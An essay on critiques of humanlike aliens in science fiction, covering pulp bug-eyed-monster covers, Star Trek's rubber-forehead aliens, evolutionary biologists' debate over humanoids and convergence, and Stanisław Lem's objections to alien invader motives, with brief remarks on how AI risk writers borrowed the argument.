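# Critiques of anthropomorphic aliens in science fiction and their use in AI risk writing

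## Humanlike aliens and the pulp covers that became the standard example

Readers, biologists and novelists have long complained that the aliens in science fiction are too much like humans. Since the 2000s, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed this complaint to argue that a machine need not have human goals. Their standard example is the kind of magazine cover on which a monster with bulging eyes, and often tentacles or claws, carries off a young woman in a torn dress. Such covers come from the pulps, the cheap American fiction magazines in which much science fiction first appeared between the 1920s and the early 1950s.

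An alien can be too human in its body, its mind, or both. The objection to a human body is biological, because life on another planet would evolve separately and there is little reason to expect it to have two arms, two legs and a face. This objection doesn't apply to the monster on the cover, because hardly anything about its body is human. But the artist has given it the tastes of a human male, even though it has no human ancestry. *Mind Projection Fallacy* (2008), by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats this mistake as projecting one's own mind onto the world.

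Anthropomorphism here means ascribing human traits, mainly human motives and emotions, to something that may lack them. A viewer who assumes that the monster lusts after the woman is anthropomorphising it. A drive is a standing motive, such as lust, anger, curiosity or the wish to survive. The cover suggests that the monster's drive is lust, while the woman's strongest drive is presumably the wish to survive. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. If the monster just wants to have the woman, having her is a final goal. If it wants a hostage or a laboratory specimen, carrying her off is an instrumental goal, though the picture could look the same.

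This keeps the objection within bounds. The lust is implausible, but the kidnapping need not be, because an alien with no interest in women as women might still have some use for one. The pulp writer G. W. Thomas (2016), in *How bug-eyed was my monster*, describes a cover on *Thrilling Wonder Stories* for June 1939 where large aliens with big eyes film human captives in a zoo. Nobody in that scene need desire anybody. (The aliens are still rather human, since keeping zoos and making films are things that people do.)

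### The magazines and their artists

Bug-eyed monsters are older than the specialised science fiction magazines. Edgar Rice Burroughs, whose Martian romances began in 1912, gave his green Martians large eyes and one of his Martian beasts the eyes of a fly. Thomas counts these as the first bug-eyed monsters of the pulps. The first science fiction magazines made little use of them. Hugo Gernsback founded *Amazing Stories* in 1926 with Frank R. Paul as his cover artist, and Paul liked to paint machines. When Gernsback lost control of *Amazing* in 1929, he started *Science Wonder Stories* and promised that its stories would be "clean, CLEAN from beginning to end", according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wonder Stories* entry. Paul painted its covers too, and nearly all showed aircraft, spaceships or enormous machinery.

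*Astounding Stories of Super Science*, which began in January 1930, is the magazine people usually accuse of running monster covers. On its first cover, a hero punches a giant beetle while a woman in a fur dress looks on. Thomas examined all 34 covers that H. W. Wessolowski painted for the magazine under its first owner, the Clayton chain, which failed in 1933. He found bug-eyed monsters on six, or about 18 per cent, and gorillas on three. Spaceships and technology were the most prominent subjects, and few women appeared after the first issue. Thomas looked for large eyes, so his count would miss monsters with small ones, and he writes as an enthusiast for the magazine, but he names the issues, so anyone can check them. His count is strong evidence against the claim that every cover of the early 1930s paired a slavering monster with a victim.

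The motif took its familiar form later, mostly at one publisher. Standard Magazines acquired Gernsback's failing *Wonder Stories* and relaunched it in August 1936 as *Thrilling Wonder Stories*. Its editor, Mort Weisinger, had an openly juvenile policy, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Weisinger, Mort* entry. Howard V. Brown painted the early covers, and the encyclopedia's *Bug-Eyed Monsters* entry singles out his monsters as archetypal. Earle K. Bergey succeeded him with the September 1940 issue. According to the encyclopedia's *Thrilling Wonder Stories* entry, Bergey's paintings moved the emphasis from the monster to the scantily clad woman under threat.

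Bergey's covers followed a formula. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Startling Stories*, a companion to *Thrilling Wonder* from the same publisher, describes it as a rugged hero, a desperate heroine in a metallic bikini or in disarray, and a hideous alien. The encyclopedia's *Bergey, Earle K* entry credits him with 59 covers for *Thrilling Wonder* and 58 for *Startling*. That is more than half the covers of each magazine, since *Thrilling Wonder* ran to 111 issues and *Startling* to 99.

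The other magazine that critics associate with the motif is *Planet Stories*, which Fiction House published from 1939 to 1955. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the magazine calls its covers "garish in the extreme". They often showed leering bug-eyed monsters pursuing human women. The encyclopedia's *Sex* entry calls this "an obvious absurdity" and refers readers to its article on scientific errors.

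It is hard to say how often covers showed the full scene of a monster with a captive woman. Thomas names a dozen issues of *Thrilling Wonder* with bug-eyed monsters between 1936 and 1948, but he leaves the list incomplete and does not record which of them also show a woman. In *Cities in Flight*, Menadue (2018) used a catalogue of 5,705 science fiction cover images, which would be large enough to settle the question, but he searched it for tropical cities. Impressions are a poor substitute for a count. Thomas remarks that every later Bergey cover for *Thrilling Wonder* has a woman in danger, but the blog Science Fiction Ruminations (2012) points to Bergey's December 1946 cover, on which a woman shoots aliens while skiing, and his December 1952 cover for *Space Stories*, on which women defend their spaceship against pink aliens.

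### Bug-eyed monsters and the readers who objected

The bug-eyed monsters of the pulp covers got their name from a reader's joke. In the letter column of *Thrilling Wonder Stories* for August 1939, Martin Alger, a fan from Michigan, announced the Society for the Prevention of Bug-Eyed Monsters on the Covers of Science-Fiction Publications, or SFTPOBEMOTCOSFP. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *bug-eyed monster* entry reproduces the announcement and gives it as the earliest known use of the phrase. Alger closed by asking for complete novels and "more civilized covers". He was parodying other fans as much as the magazine. Fancyclopedia's *Martin Alger* explains that his society mocked the organisations of the "Staple War", a comic feud in fandom between groups known by long strings of initials. The society seems to have existed only in the letter. In January 1941 the magazine printed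 another letter from Alger, in which he shortened "bug-eyed monster" to BEM.

The image of the bug-eyed monster is older than the phrase, which has led to rival claims about which monster was the original. Black Gate's *The Original Bug-Eyed Monster* (2014) identifies it as the one on the May 1931 cover of *Astounding*, while one reader in the article's discussion prefers Burroughs's green Martians.

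Alger wrote that a cover had inspired him, but it was probably not the cover of the issue that printed his letter. *Thrilling Wonder Stories, Aug '39* (mporcius, 2025), a blog post, describes that cover as showing soldiers from several centuries watching from a time machine while two dinosaurs fight to the death. Other letters in the column respond to an earlier issue, and the magazine came out every two months, so the previous issue was June 1939. Alger's letter, the founding protest against bug-eyed monsters, may therefore have been a response to the June cover, which shows aliens filming their captives.

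But in October 1939 a reader named G. M. Aylesworth wrote to *Thrilling Wonder* that he liked his monstrosities bug-eyed, and that "the farther out their orbs bulge, the better". Readers of *Weird Tales*, a horror and fantasy magazine, had been similarly divided over its covers a few years earlier. Its main cover artist in the mid-1930s, Margaret Brundage, specialised in nudes. In *The Changing Role of Women in Science Fiction*, Hemmings examines the magazine's letter columns and concludes that most readers enjoyed the covers. One correspondent complained in October 1933 that the nudes made the magazine look trashy when its stories were not. Another, in January 1934, liked the covers but voted against them, because they misled people who did not know the magazine and because he had to mutilate his copy before lending it to a maiden aunt. A third could not see what was shocking about a nude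 girl. Bergey's covers may have been less popular, since Murania Press, a publisher of books on the pulps, reports that readers of the time mostly disliked them.

In their letters, these readers argued about taste, respectability and false advertising. None of them raised the objection that later critics found convincing, that a creature from another planet would have no reason to want the woman. Alger wanted the monsters off the covers, so giving them more plausible motives probably wouldn't have satisfied him.

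### Covers and contents

The readers who complained of false advertising had good reason. Through the 1930s and 1940s, the illustrations were more sexually charged than the stories they accompanied, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls "milk-and-water stories". One exception was *Marvel Science Stories*, which for a time printed titles such as "Lust Rides the Roller Coaster". At *Astounding*, under its later editor John W. Campbell, the assistant editor Kay Tarrant was famous for persuading writers to cut anything that might offend. The stories in *Planet Stories* matched its covers more closely, at least in their melodrama.

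The three stories that mporcius read in the August 1939 *Thrilling Wonder* are a small sample of what its buyers got. In one, a man with a tail recounts his years as a slave of giant bird-men. In another, invaders from Sirius, whom a now-vanished race repelled more than ten thousand years earlier, return with better defences and destroy much of the Earth. The third involves three human biologists on Pluto, a love triangle, a space pirate and a specimen that turns out to be alive. In mporcius's retelling, no alien in these stories desires a woman. The only character who stares at one is the human narrator of the third story, when his crewmate takes off her space suit.

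Many of the aliens still think like humans. The bird-men keep slaves and have social classes, and mporcius suspects a satire on the Earth of the 1930s. The Sirians behave like a defeated power that has rearmed. The stories had largely dropped the lust but still gave aliens human minds, which critics would later object to. A critic who looks only at the covers will miss most of these cases.

Desire between species appeared in the fiction of the period, but rarely in the arrangement shown on the covers. Burroughs's hero marries a Martian princess, and their child develops in a large egg kept in an incubator. In C. L. Moore's "Shambleau", printed in *Weird Tales* in November 1933, a Medusa-like creature holds a man in a state of ecstatic horror. The human is male in both stories. Philip José Farmer's *The Lovers*, printed in *Startling Stories* in August 1952, was among the first magazine stories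 to treat love between species seriously.

### Who chose the covers, and why

The covers are probably weak evidence of anthropomorphism, because the history of why they were painted suggests that artists' and editors' beliefs about extraterrestrial life had little to do with it. Standard Magazines brought in Bergey and a second artist, Rudolph Belarski, "precisely to give their publications a bit of overt sex appeal", according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, and so to attract young men browsing at newsstands. Bergey's first pulp covers were for pin-up magazines such as *Pep*, *Snappy* and *La Paree*, according to the biographical site Pulp Artists, and he had painted women for years before he was asked to add aliens.

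Ned Pines, who owned the company, also owned the paperback publisher Popular Library, and from the late 1940s he had both artists give its books the same treatment. In 1950 Popular Library reissued *The Private Life of Helen of Troy*, a staid book from 1925, with a cover that showed the outline of Helen's nipples through her dress. After Congress put pressure on the firm and the magazines began losing ground to more upmarket rivals, Pines changed the policy, which didn't require anyone involved to change their mind about aliens. Bergey then painted spacecraft and hardware just as well.

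The editor of *Weird Tales* directed its cover art. In an interview that Hemmings cites, Brundage said she would receive a story, submit three sketches of a particular scene at the editor's request, and then spend a week on the finished pastel, for which the magazine paid her 90 dollars. He once asked her to enlarge a breast, and she refused because it would be out of proportion. The drawings inside the magazine were much tamer, which Hemmings attributes to the covers' need to attract people who did not subscribe. Some covers did not illustrate an existing story. Brundage painted one in 1933 on the theme of "universality", and *Thrilling Wonder* held a contest in which readers made up the story for the dinosaur fight on its August 1939 cover.

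The monster was also replaceable. Amazing Stories' *Dress For the Occasion* describes Norman Saunders's cover for the May 1951 *Marvel Science*, on which two men in proper spacesuits manhandle a woman in a negligee. The picture would change very little if a tentacled creature replaced the men. Robert Lesser, an authority on pulp art quoted by Gizmodo, thought the covers offered a rescue fantasy in which the viewer would save the girl from her attacker and she would be very grateful. On that reading, the cover is about what the viewer wants, and the attacker only has to look like a villain.

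Most of this evidence is second-hand, from reference works and interviews, and includes no publishers' memoranda or sales figures for individual covers. It is also strongest for one company. But the pattern is difficult to explain except by what each publisher wanted. Paul painted machines for Gernsback, who wanted to seem clean and educational, while Bergey painted women in peril for Pines, who wanted young men to stop at the newsstand. In a caption to such a cover in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also ranks the publisher's interest in sales as the most likely explanation.

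Fredric Brown's novel *What Mad Universe* includes a joke that works only if readers already know that pulp covers don't depict anything real. The novel appeared in *Startling Stories* in September 1948, behind a Bergey cover. In a passage that the pulp blogger William Lampkin (2010) reprints in *What's with those skimpy spacesuits*, the hero has landed in a universe where women who work on spaceships really do wear green bras and very brief trunks. When he mentions the covers of a magazine called *Surprising Stories*, a woman asks him why anyone would put such pictures on it unless women dressed like that, and he can't think of an answer.

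The *Encyclopedia*'s entry on sex interprets the covers as more than salesmanship. It attributes the alien's menace to a fear of its superior sexual capacity, and compares this with white men's stereotypes about black men. That may well be right about some covers, and it would explain why the formula sold. But this reading makes the covers evidence about human anxieties and doesn't establish what anyone thought an alien would be like.

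The commercial explanation does not fully rule out anthropomorphism either. A cover had a second or two to attract a passer-by, who had to see at once what the monster was after, and the artist could rely on him to assume a human motive. The covers are therefore weak evidence of what people would have said about aliens if asked, but somewhat better evidence of what they assumed unprompted. Even this is an inference from publishers' continued use of the formula.

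J. E. Svilpis offered a more systematic way of reading the covers in an article on science fiction magazine illustration, mainly from the 1950s. According to the abstract in *Science Fiction Studies* (1983), he treats the pictures as statements in a visual code with a syntax and a semantics. The same image can illustrate an actual story, outline a possible one, identify the magazine's genre, or comment on that genre. His main example is the rocketship, which has both technological and phallic associations. The abstract does not mention monsters, but the scheme extends easily to them. As a story illustration, a monster clutching a woman implies something silly about what some alien wants. As a genre notice, it means roughly that the buyer will find adventure, danger and a pretty girl inside, and has nothing to do with alien psychology. A critic who cites the cover as a mistake about aliens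 is reading it as a story illustration, but the history of the covers mostly supports reading it as a genre notice.

### The cases that followed

From the 1960s, television popularised a much more human alien than the pulp monster, played by an actor with a small prosthetic on his forehead. Biologists objected to the humanlike body as well as the humanlike mind. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem was more concerned with motives. His essay on the Strugatsky brothers' novel *Roadside Picnic*, in the same issue of *Science Fiction Studies* as Svilpis's article, faults even H. G. Wells's hideous Martians for thinking like people, and elsewhere he asked whether a thinking machine would have human drives. In 2008 Yudkowsky returned to the monster and the torn dress, and he and Bostrom applied the same reasoning to AI. Sceptics have since argued that the warnings about AI are themselves anthropomorphic.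 The newest case is the language model, an AI system trained first to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to act as an assistant or agent. Unlike the monster on the cover, it might have picked up human motives from an obvious source, the human writing it was trained on.

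## Television's rubber-forehead aliens and the biologists who objected

Fans use the term "rubber-forehead aliens" for television aliens played by actors in small prosthetics, whether on the forehead, nose or ears. Viewers associate them most with *Star Trek*, an American series that ran on NBC from 1966 to 1969 and was followed by several successor series from 1987. Most *Star Trek* aliens have human bodies as well as human desires, which gave biologists more to object to than the pulp monster did.

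### Why the aliens of *Star Trek* look human

The simplest reason television aliens looked human is that only humans were available to play them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Humanoids of Star Trek*, points out that computer graphics were nowhere near good enough for film in the 1960s, so actors had to play any alien that visibly interacted with the crew. Aliens that needed only a voice could take stranger forms, such as a talking pool of tar.

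Gene Roddenberry, who created *Star Trek*, planned for humanlike aliens from the start. He gave NBC the first draft of his proposal on 11 March 1964, and io9's *Read the first draft of Gene Roddenberry's Star Trek pitch* reprints a passage in which the characters travel to worlds "similar" to our own. Roddenberry wrote that the key to the format was "parallel worlds", whose plants, animals, people and social history would resemble Earth's. The captain's orders limited landings to planets "approximating [E]arth-Mars conditions, life, and social orders". According to TVLine's *Star Trek's Elegant In-Universe Reason For Why Most Alien Races Are Humanoid*, the producer Robert Justman developed this idea in a memo of April 1966 because he was worried about the cost of spacesuits and of rigging up actors to fly on planets without gravity. He suggested that, in the story, Earth's scientists had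 already plotted the regions likely to support life as we know it, and that the ship's main job was to visit civilisations "which we can relate to".

Justman's idea is a selection effect. The crew keeps meeting humanlike beings because someone sends it to places where they are likely to live. This explains the breathable air, but it depends on the assumption that a planet like Earth will have inhabitants like us, which biologists disputed.

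Cost also changed the first aliens the series filmed. In Roddenberry's original script for the pilot, "The Cage", "crab creatures" keep a human captain in a kind of zoo, much like the aliens on the June 1939 cover of *Thrilling Wonder Stories*. CBR, drawing on a book Roddenberry co-wrote, reports that the production team turned the crabs into slim humanoids with enlarged heads. Actors in make-up were cheaper, and the team feared that crabs would remind viewers of low-budget 1950s monster films.

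The producers had reasons besides money to keep aliens humanlike. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, Roddenberry told an interviewer that completely alien characters would look ridiculous and be twice as hard to act. The wiki adds that audiences struggle to empathise with a character whose eyes and mouth they can't see. It cites no study for this, but the producers clearly believed something similar. In Logan's *Master of the Universe* (2016), Michael Westmore, who designed the make-up for the successor series over 18 years, says that Roddenberry and his fellow producer Rick Berman let him do anything he liked as long as viewers could see the eyes and the actor could talk. The studio was shooting a new episode every seven days, and Westmore said he had "no time for the ultimate alien", so he worked from books on animals. He based the ridged foreheads of the Klingons, a warrior species,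 on pictures of dinosaur vertebrae, and modelled the soldiers called Jem'Hadar on dinosaurs and rhinoceroses.

The human minds were deliberate. In an oral history in Smithsonian Magazine, Roddenberry says he wanted to write about sex, religion, politics and Vietnam, and thought he could get this past the censors if it happened to "little green people" on other planets. He also disliked quarrels among the crew, which left the writers to find their conflict elsewhere. Fitzpatrick (2016), in *Why Aliens Are So Important to Star Trek*, observes that a human character can be logical, greedy and lustful within a single episode, while an alien species usually has one dominant drive, such as conquest or the pursuit of wealth. Berman says there that the aliens let the writers represent "all the different qualities of humanity". (Lem had a separate complaint about science fiction, that its alien cultures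 are too uniform.)

An alien with a recognisably human mind is a human in a funny suit, whatever its shape. The magazine editor Stanley Schmidt (2004) quotes a panel description from the 2003 World Science Fiction Convention, according to which television aliens typically behave in ways "less bizarre than some members of your own family". Roddenberry and Berman would probably have agreed, since they wanted stories about people. Their aliens are therefore no better evidence of what anyone expected to find in space than the pulp covers are.

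### Two explanations inside the story

The writers sometimes tried to explain the resemblance. In "Bread and Circuses" (1968), the crew finds a planet where the Roman Empire has survived into an age of television and televises gladiator fights. Captain Kirk attributes this to "Hodgkin's Law of Parallel Planet Development", under which similar planets develop in similar ways. The law restates the premise of Roddenberry's pitch without explaining how such parallels would arise.

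"The Chase" (1993), an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, does explain why the show's aliens look human, and a reader cited it in reply to Brooks. In the episode, an extinct humanoid species explains in a recorded message that its explorers found no one like themselves in the galaxy, so they seeded many young planets with their DNA. The humans, Klingons and others who hear the message are their descendants.

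Common descent explains resemblance much better than a law of parallel development does, because it is the reason humans look like chimpanzees. But it can't explain humanoid aliens by itself, since everything alive on Earth has a common ancestor and hardly any of it looks human. The writers seem to have noticed this, because the message describes seeded codes that directed evolution towards the humanoid form.

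### The argument from history

Naturalists once believed in such a plan. In *Little Men and Flying Saucers*, an essay collected in *The Immense Journey* (1957), the anthropologist Loren Eiseley describes an early nineteenth-century doctrine he calls geological prophecy. Its adherents read extinct fish and reptiles as signs that man was coming. One of them, William Williams, argued that if the vertebrates of Earth foreshadow man, so do any vertebrates on Jupiter or Neptune. Darwin replaced the plan with undirected variation sorted by natural selection, which Eiseley argues makes evolution on each world "a series of unique historical events".

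Eiseley (1953), in *Is Man Alone in Space?*, had already argued that artists who drew two-footed, thin-legged, big-chested Martians ignored the history that produces an organism's body. The human body is a modified vertebrate body, and vertebrates arose in the rivers of the early Earth, which depended on water circulating from the seas. Mars has no seas and probably never had any like ours, so Eiseley thought no creature there could "rise on a spine like ours". Upright posture came much later, after our ancestors had spent a long time in the trees.

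Eiseley also considered the many unrelated animals on Earth that look alike. One example was an Amazon caterpillar that startled the explorer Henry Bates because it resembled a poisonous viper. The caterpillar benefits because its enemies avoid vipers, so the resemblance depends on both animals living in the same place. This kind of mimicry therefore can't produce humanlike aliens. In *Life Beyond Earth and the Evolutionary Synthesis*, Vakoch (2013) quotes Eiseley's remark that no animal is likely to imitate "a creature upon which it has never set eyes".

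The best-known version of the argument is by the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson. *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (Simpson, 1964) dismisses science fiction as "mere entertainment" and criticises scientists instead. Simpson allowed that the universe is large enough to contain many planets with life. But chemistry only gets life started, and what happens next depends on mutation, recombination (the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction) and selection. Mutation and recombination produce variants, and the environment at the time determines which of them last. The species alive today would therefore have been different if the starting point, or any later stage, had been different. The fossil record fits this, since Simpson found no central line in it leading from single-celled animals to man.

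The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky made the same argument with numbers. Suppose that another planet had every species that lived on Earth in the Eocene, the epoch that ended about 34 million years ago. For humans to evolve there, Dobzhansky estimated, roughly 50,000 genes would have to undergo the same mutations and the same selection again. (Geneticists now put the number of human protein-coding genes at nearer 20,000, which makes little difference to the argument.)

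All this shows that one particular history is very unlikely to repeat. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, and multiplying many numbers below one gives a tiny result. But the probability of a *type* of creature is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that lead to it. Simpson is right if only one history leads to a humanlike alien, but if a great many do, the sum could be substantial even though each term is tiny. Much of the later dispute is about how many such histories there are, which depends on how closely the alien has to resemble a human.

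The astronomer Carl Sagan's answer depended on how closely the alien resembled humans. In an essay on science fiction in *Broca's Brain* (1979), he wrote that Mr Spock, who has a human mother and a Vulcan father, is genetically less probable than a cross between a man and an artichoke. Humans and artichokes use the same genetic code and have a common ancestor, which lived about 1.5 billion years ago according to the figures in Lineweaver's *Paleontological Tests* (2007). If Vulcans evolved separately from life on Earth, Spock's parents would have no common ancestor.

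But Sagan was optimistic about finding intelligence. In a 1995 debate with the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, which Lineweaver reprints in part, Sagan said that the search was for any creature that could build and operate a radio telescope, and that "despite Star Trek" nobody was searching for humanoids. He said there might be many evolutionary pathways to such a creature, "each unlikely".

In *Evolving the Alien* (2002), the biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart divide the features of life on Earth into universals, which we should expect elsewhere, and parochials, which we shouldn't. A universal is a feature that evolved several times independently, as flight did in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so it probably solves a common problem and would evolve on other planets too. A parochial is a feature that evolved once and that later species inherited, such as having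 five fingers.

Rubber-forehead aliens do badly on this test. Eyes are universal, but we share the arrangement of two eyes above a nose above a mouth with other vertebrates because we inherited it. A Klingon has an altered forehead but nearly every parochial human feature.

### The reply from convergence

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Fish and whales have similar shapes because both adapted to moving through water, although the ancestors of whales lived on land. Marsupial and placental mammals each produced a sabre-toothed carnivore. Mayr concluded from his own research that eyes had evolved at least 40 times in unrelated lineages.

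The oceanographer and ecologist Robert Bieri used convergence to defend humanoid aliens in "Humanoids on Other Planets?" (1964), published the same year as Simpson's article. He argued that the chemical elements have the same properties everywhere and that only a few forms of energy are available to living things. These constraints limit the designs that work, which is why animals on Earth vary less than one might imagine. After listing the features he thought universal, he predicted that intelligent aliens "will look an awful lot like us". *Xenology*, a survey of writing on extraterrestrial life, lists 13 writers in the pro-humanoid camp and 15 in the opposing one.

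Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, later made a stronger case because he collected far more examples. He took the title of *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* (Conway Morris, 2003) from Simpson and added the question mark. He grants that no other planet will repeat our exact history, but in a passage that Vakoch quotes, he says that what matters is the likelihood of each step towards "our humanness", and that convergence makes the steps very probable, if not inevitable. Like Sagan, he sums over many histories, but he expects a far more humanlike result. He is much more pessimistic about the origin of life, so he expects few planets with life.

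Critics of the convergence argument have replied in two ways. Mayr accepted that eyes had evolved independently 40 times but pointed out that high intelligence had evolved only once, so the argument from repeated evolution doesn't extend to intelligence. Dobzhansky had also noted that similar environments often lead to divergence, and a list of convergences leaves those cases out.

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver questions whether the 40 origins of eyes were independent. Life on Earth is about 4 billion years old, and the animals that evolved eyes separately shared ancestors until roughly 500 million years ago. Their lineages have therefore been independent for only about 12 per cent of their history. During the other 88 per cent, their shared ancestors evolved the biochemistry for detecting light and the genes that control how a body develops, so the lineages were "working in the same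 workshop, with the same tools". Aliens would not share this ancestry, and Lineweaver concludes that convergence among animals on Earth is little evidence of what aliens would evolve.

This weakens the convergence argument, but I doubt it defeats it.

Light travels in straight lines on every planet, and a lens focuses it well whatever genes an animal has. This physics made eyes useful, although lineages on Earth evolved them so easily because they shared a genetic toolkit. Lineweaver still supports the search for alien signals, partly because he might be wrong about the evidence.

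The two sides disagree less about bodies than they seem to. Convergent evolution gives some reason to expect eyes on another planet, and perhaps limbs that can handle tools, but very little reason to expect a humanoid like a Klingon. Whales evolved the shape of fish but still breathe air. The animals that most resemble humans are our close relatives, a pattern Yudkowsky later used to parody the convergence argument in *Humans in Funny Suits*.

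### From bodies to minds

Neither side's argument about bodies establishes what an alien would want. The fact that eyes evolved forty separate times is not evidence that anger or lust would evolve more than once. Simpson did extend his conclusion to minds. In a passage quoted in Counterbalance's *Could E.T. Call Home?*, he says it is extremely unlikely that anything "enough like us for real communication of thought" exists within our reach. Conway Morris disagrees, and objects to the idea that an alien biosphere would have no music and "no sounds of laughter".

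Eiseley is less consistent. *Little Men and Flying Saucers* mocks the bird men and lizard men of space fiction as humans in ill-fitting coats of feathers, with "an eye for the pretty girl" who steps out of the spaceship. The readers of *Thrilling Wonder* never made this objection. Yet at the end of the essay, Eiseley gives human loneliness to aliens that lack human bodies and lust. He imagines them with strange organs at the controls of great instruments, looking out into space and "yearning as we yearn".

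The best argument for giving aliens humanlike motives is that social animals on any planet might face the same problems. Nautilus recounts one that Darwin noticed, which is that selfish behaviour can help an individual survive, while self-sacrifice helps the group. Any species that lives in groups has to deal with this conflict, and its solution might involve something like loyalty or anger at cheats.

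Ants are a good test, because their lineage separated from ours about 600 million years ago and their societies evolved independently. Eiseley counted at least 30 separate origins of complex social life among insects. Some ants grow fungus for food, and some fight wars with neighbouring colonies. Conway Morris finds it striking both that these societies converged with ours and that they are "almost alien".

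The behaviour has converged, but there is little sign that the motives have. Most worker ants never reproduce. They raise the offspring of their mother, the queen, and genes that make workers help can spread because the workers' relatives carry them too. Humans cooperate a great deal with people they aren't related to, who might cheat them, and anger and gratitude help sustain this cooperation. An ant colony can farm and fight without either emotion. Some ants raid other nests and carry off the young, which grow up to work for their captors, but the raiders aren't driven by lust and probably not by malice.

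Ants are only one case, and their brains are very small. A large-brained animal that remembers individuals and deals with them repeatedly might need motives closer to ours. Dolphins and chimpanzees seem to have some such motives, but as mammals they may have inherited these from an ancestor they share with us, which is Lineweaver's objection again. Octopuses have large brains and are only distant relatives, but they mostly live alone. Birds are perhaps the best compromise. Their last common ancestor with humans lived about 310 million years ago and had a small brain, and some birds now have large brains and complicated social lives. But that ancestor was a vertebrate and may already have had something like fear or aggression.

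Anger and lust also have different targets. If anger evolved on another planet as a defence against cheats and rivals, an alien could get angry at a human who cheated it. Sexual desire evolves because it leads to offspring, so animals evolve to desire members of their own species. Aliens might well reproduce sexually, and might desire each other intensely, without having any interest in the woman on the magazine cover.

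## Stanisław Lem's essays against the aliens of science fiction

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) objected to what the aliens of science fiction want and how they live, more than to how they look. His fullest statement is an essay about *Roadside Picnic*, a novel by the Russian brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. Lem dated the essay July 1975, and it came out in 1977 as an afterword to the Polish translation. An English version followed in 1983 and was reprinted in *Microworlds* (1984), a collection of his criticism.

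Lem starts from the practical difficulty of describing a being that certainly has reason and certainly isn't human. An author can't just tell readers that an alien is intelligent, because a story has to show it doing something. The easiest solution is to give the alien a nonhuman body and a human mind. In Lem's account, authors who do this assume that there can be only one form of Reason.

### The invaders who lost their motive

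Lem traces the usual alien invader back to H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898). Wells's Martians are little more than heads, and they live on human blood. Their bodies are less alien than they look, because Wells thought that human organs would also waste away and human skulls would expand. The Martians' minds are entirely familiar, and Wells describes no culture beyond their machines and their belief that might is right. Lem calls this the book's greatest weakness and wonders whether the Martians are an unintentional caricature of extreme rationalism.

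But Wells did give the Martians a reason to come. Mars is turning into a desert, and Earth is fertile and close. Conquering Earth is an instrumental goal that serves their wish to survive, and a creature without anger or cruelty could make the same plan.

According to Lem, later writers took this special case as the model for the whole genre. They kept the invasion but dropped the dying planet that had motivated it. To outdo Wells, they also made their aliens more hideous and more powerful. This made the plots less plausible, because a civilisation with fleets of starships needs Earth less than the Martians did. Lem found the same escalation in *The Day of the Triffids* by the British novelist John Wyndham, who blinds nearly all of mankind and adds poisonous plants that can walk.

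### What an invasion would cost

Lem compares the usual alien invasion in science fiction to a superpower mobilising its armies to seize a grocery store. He concludes that an invasion must always cost more than the loot is worth.

He gives no figures, so the following arithmetic is not his. An object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, about 3 × 10^7 metres per second, one kilogram carries about 4.5 × 10^14 joules, or 125 million kilowatt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that is 12.5 million dollars for every kilogram of ship, crew and weapons. Even at that speed, the journey from the nearest star takes more than forty years. The ship also has to brake when it arrives. If it brakes with a rocket, it must carry the fuel from home, and accelerating that fuel takes yet more energy. Taking a kilogram of loot home at the same speed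 costs at least another 12.5 million dollars, far more than a kilogram of gold sells for.

Wells's Martians needed far less energy for their journey than invaders from another star would. A trip between neighbouring planets takes speeds of roughly 10 kilometres per second, at which a kilogram carries 5 × 10^7 joules, or about 14 kilowatt-hours. That is nine million times less than it would carry at a tenth of the speed of light. This difference supports Lem's distinction between Wells and his imitators.

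His general rule is too strong, however, because whether a journey takes too much energy depends on how much the travellers have. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 joules every second. A ship of a thousand tonnes at a tenth of light speed has 4.5 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, which the Sun produces in about a millionth of a second. A civilisation that could use the whole output of a star could easily power the voyage, but it would hardly need to rob anyone, because it could get metals and water from asteroids and comets much nearer home. The grocery store comparison fits this case better than the rule does, because a superpower could easily seize a grocery store but would find nothing in it worth the trouble.

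The argument also applies only to plunder. Settlers who mean to stay don't have to ship anything home, although a species that can live in a ship for decades needs a planet less than Wells's Martians did. Aliens might also attack to remove a possible rival before it becomes dangerous, and then it wouldn't matter whether loot could justify the trip. Lem thought visitors could have come to fight, steal, learn or play, and that there were few other possibilities. A pre-emptive attack would presumably count as fighting, but the attacker need not enjoy it or hate anybody. So the cost argument gives good reason to doubt that aliens would come for our goods, but much less reason to think they would be harmless.

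### Sadism and uniform cultures

Lem argues that if the invaders can't be after material gain, the only motive left in these stories is pleasure. Cruelty becomes the aliens' final goal, and they destroy because they want to destroy and enslave humanity because tyranny amuses them. Lem says that science fiction turned sadism into a constant of relations between civilisations.

Lem explains this as projection, in the sense used in depth psychology. He argues that authors attributed their own fears and delusions to the universe. Yudkowsky sees a different mistake on the pulp covers, where the artist assumes that the monster shares his tastes.

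Lem gives no evidence about any author's fears, and the stories can be explained without projection. He remarks that nobody asks why a fairy-tale witch would rather eat children than chickens, since evil is there for good to defeat. A writer who borrows that convention gets a cruel invader without having any particular feelings about outer space. The pulp covers had a similarly mundane explanation. Lem's claim that these aliens have no adequate motive is better supported, and it holds regardless of what their authors felt.

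Lem wants science fiction to drop the fairy-tale convention that the world takes sides, because a writer who claims to describe the real universe has to be impartial. People kill flies but don't travel to the ends of the earth to do it, so aliens who think of us as flies shouldn't cross the galaxy to kill us. Friendly aliens are no improvement if the author has only replaced hostility with kindness. Lem mentions two plots that don't explain why the aliens made the journey. In one, popular during the Cold War, they take away human free will to protect us from ourselves. In the other, they delay their attack long enough for humanity to unite.

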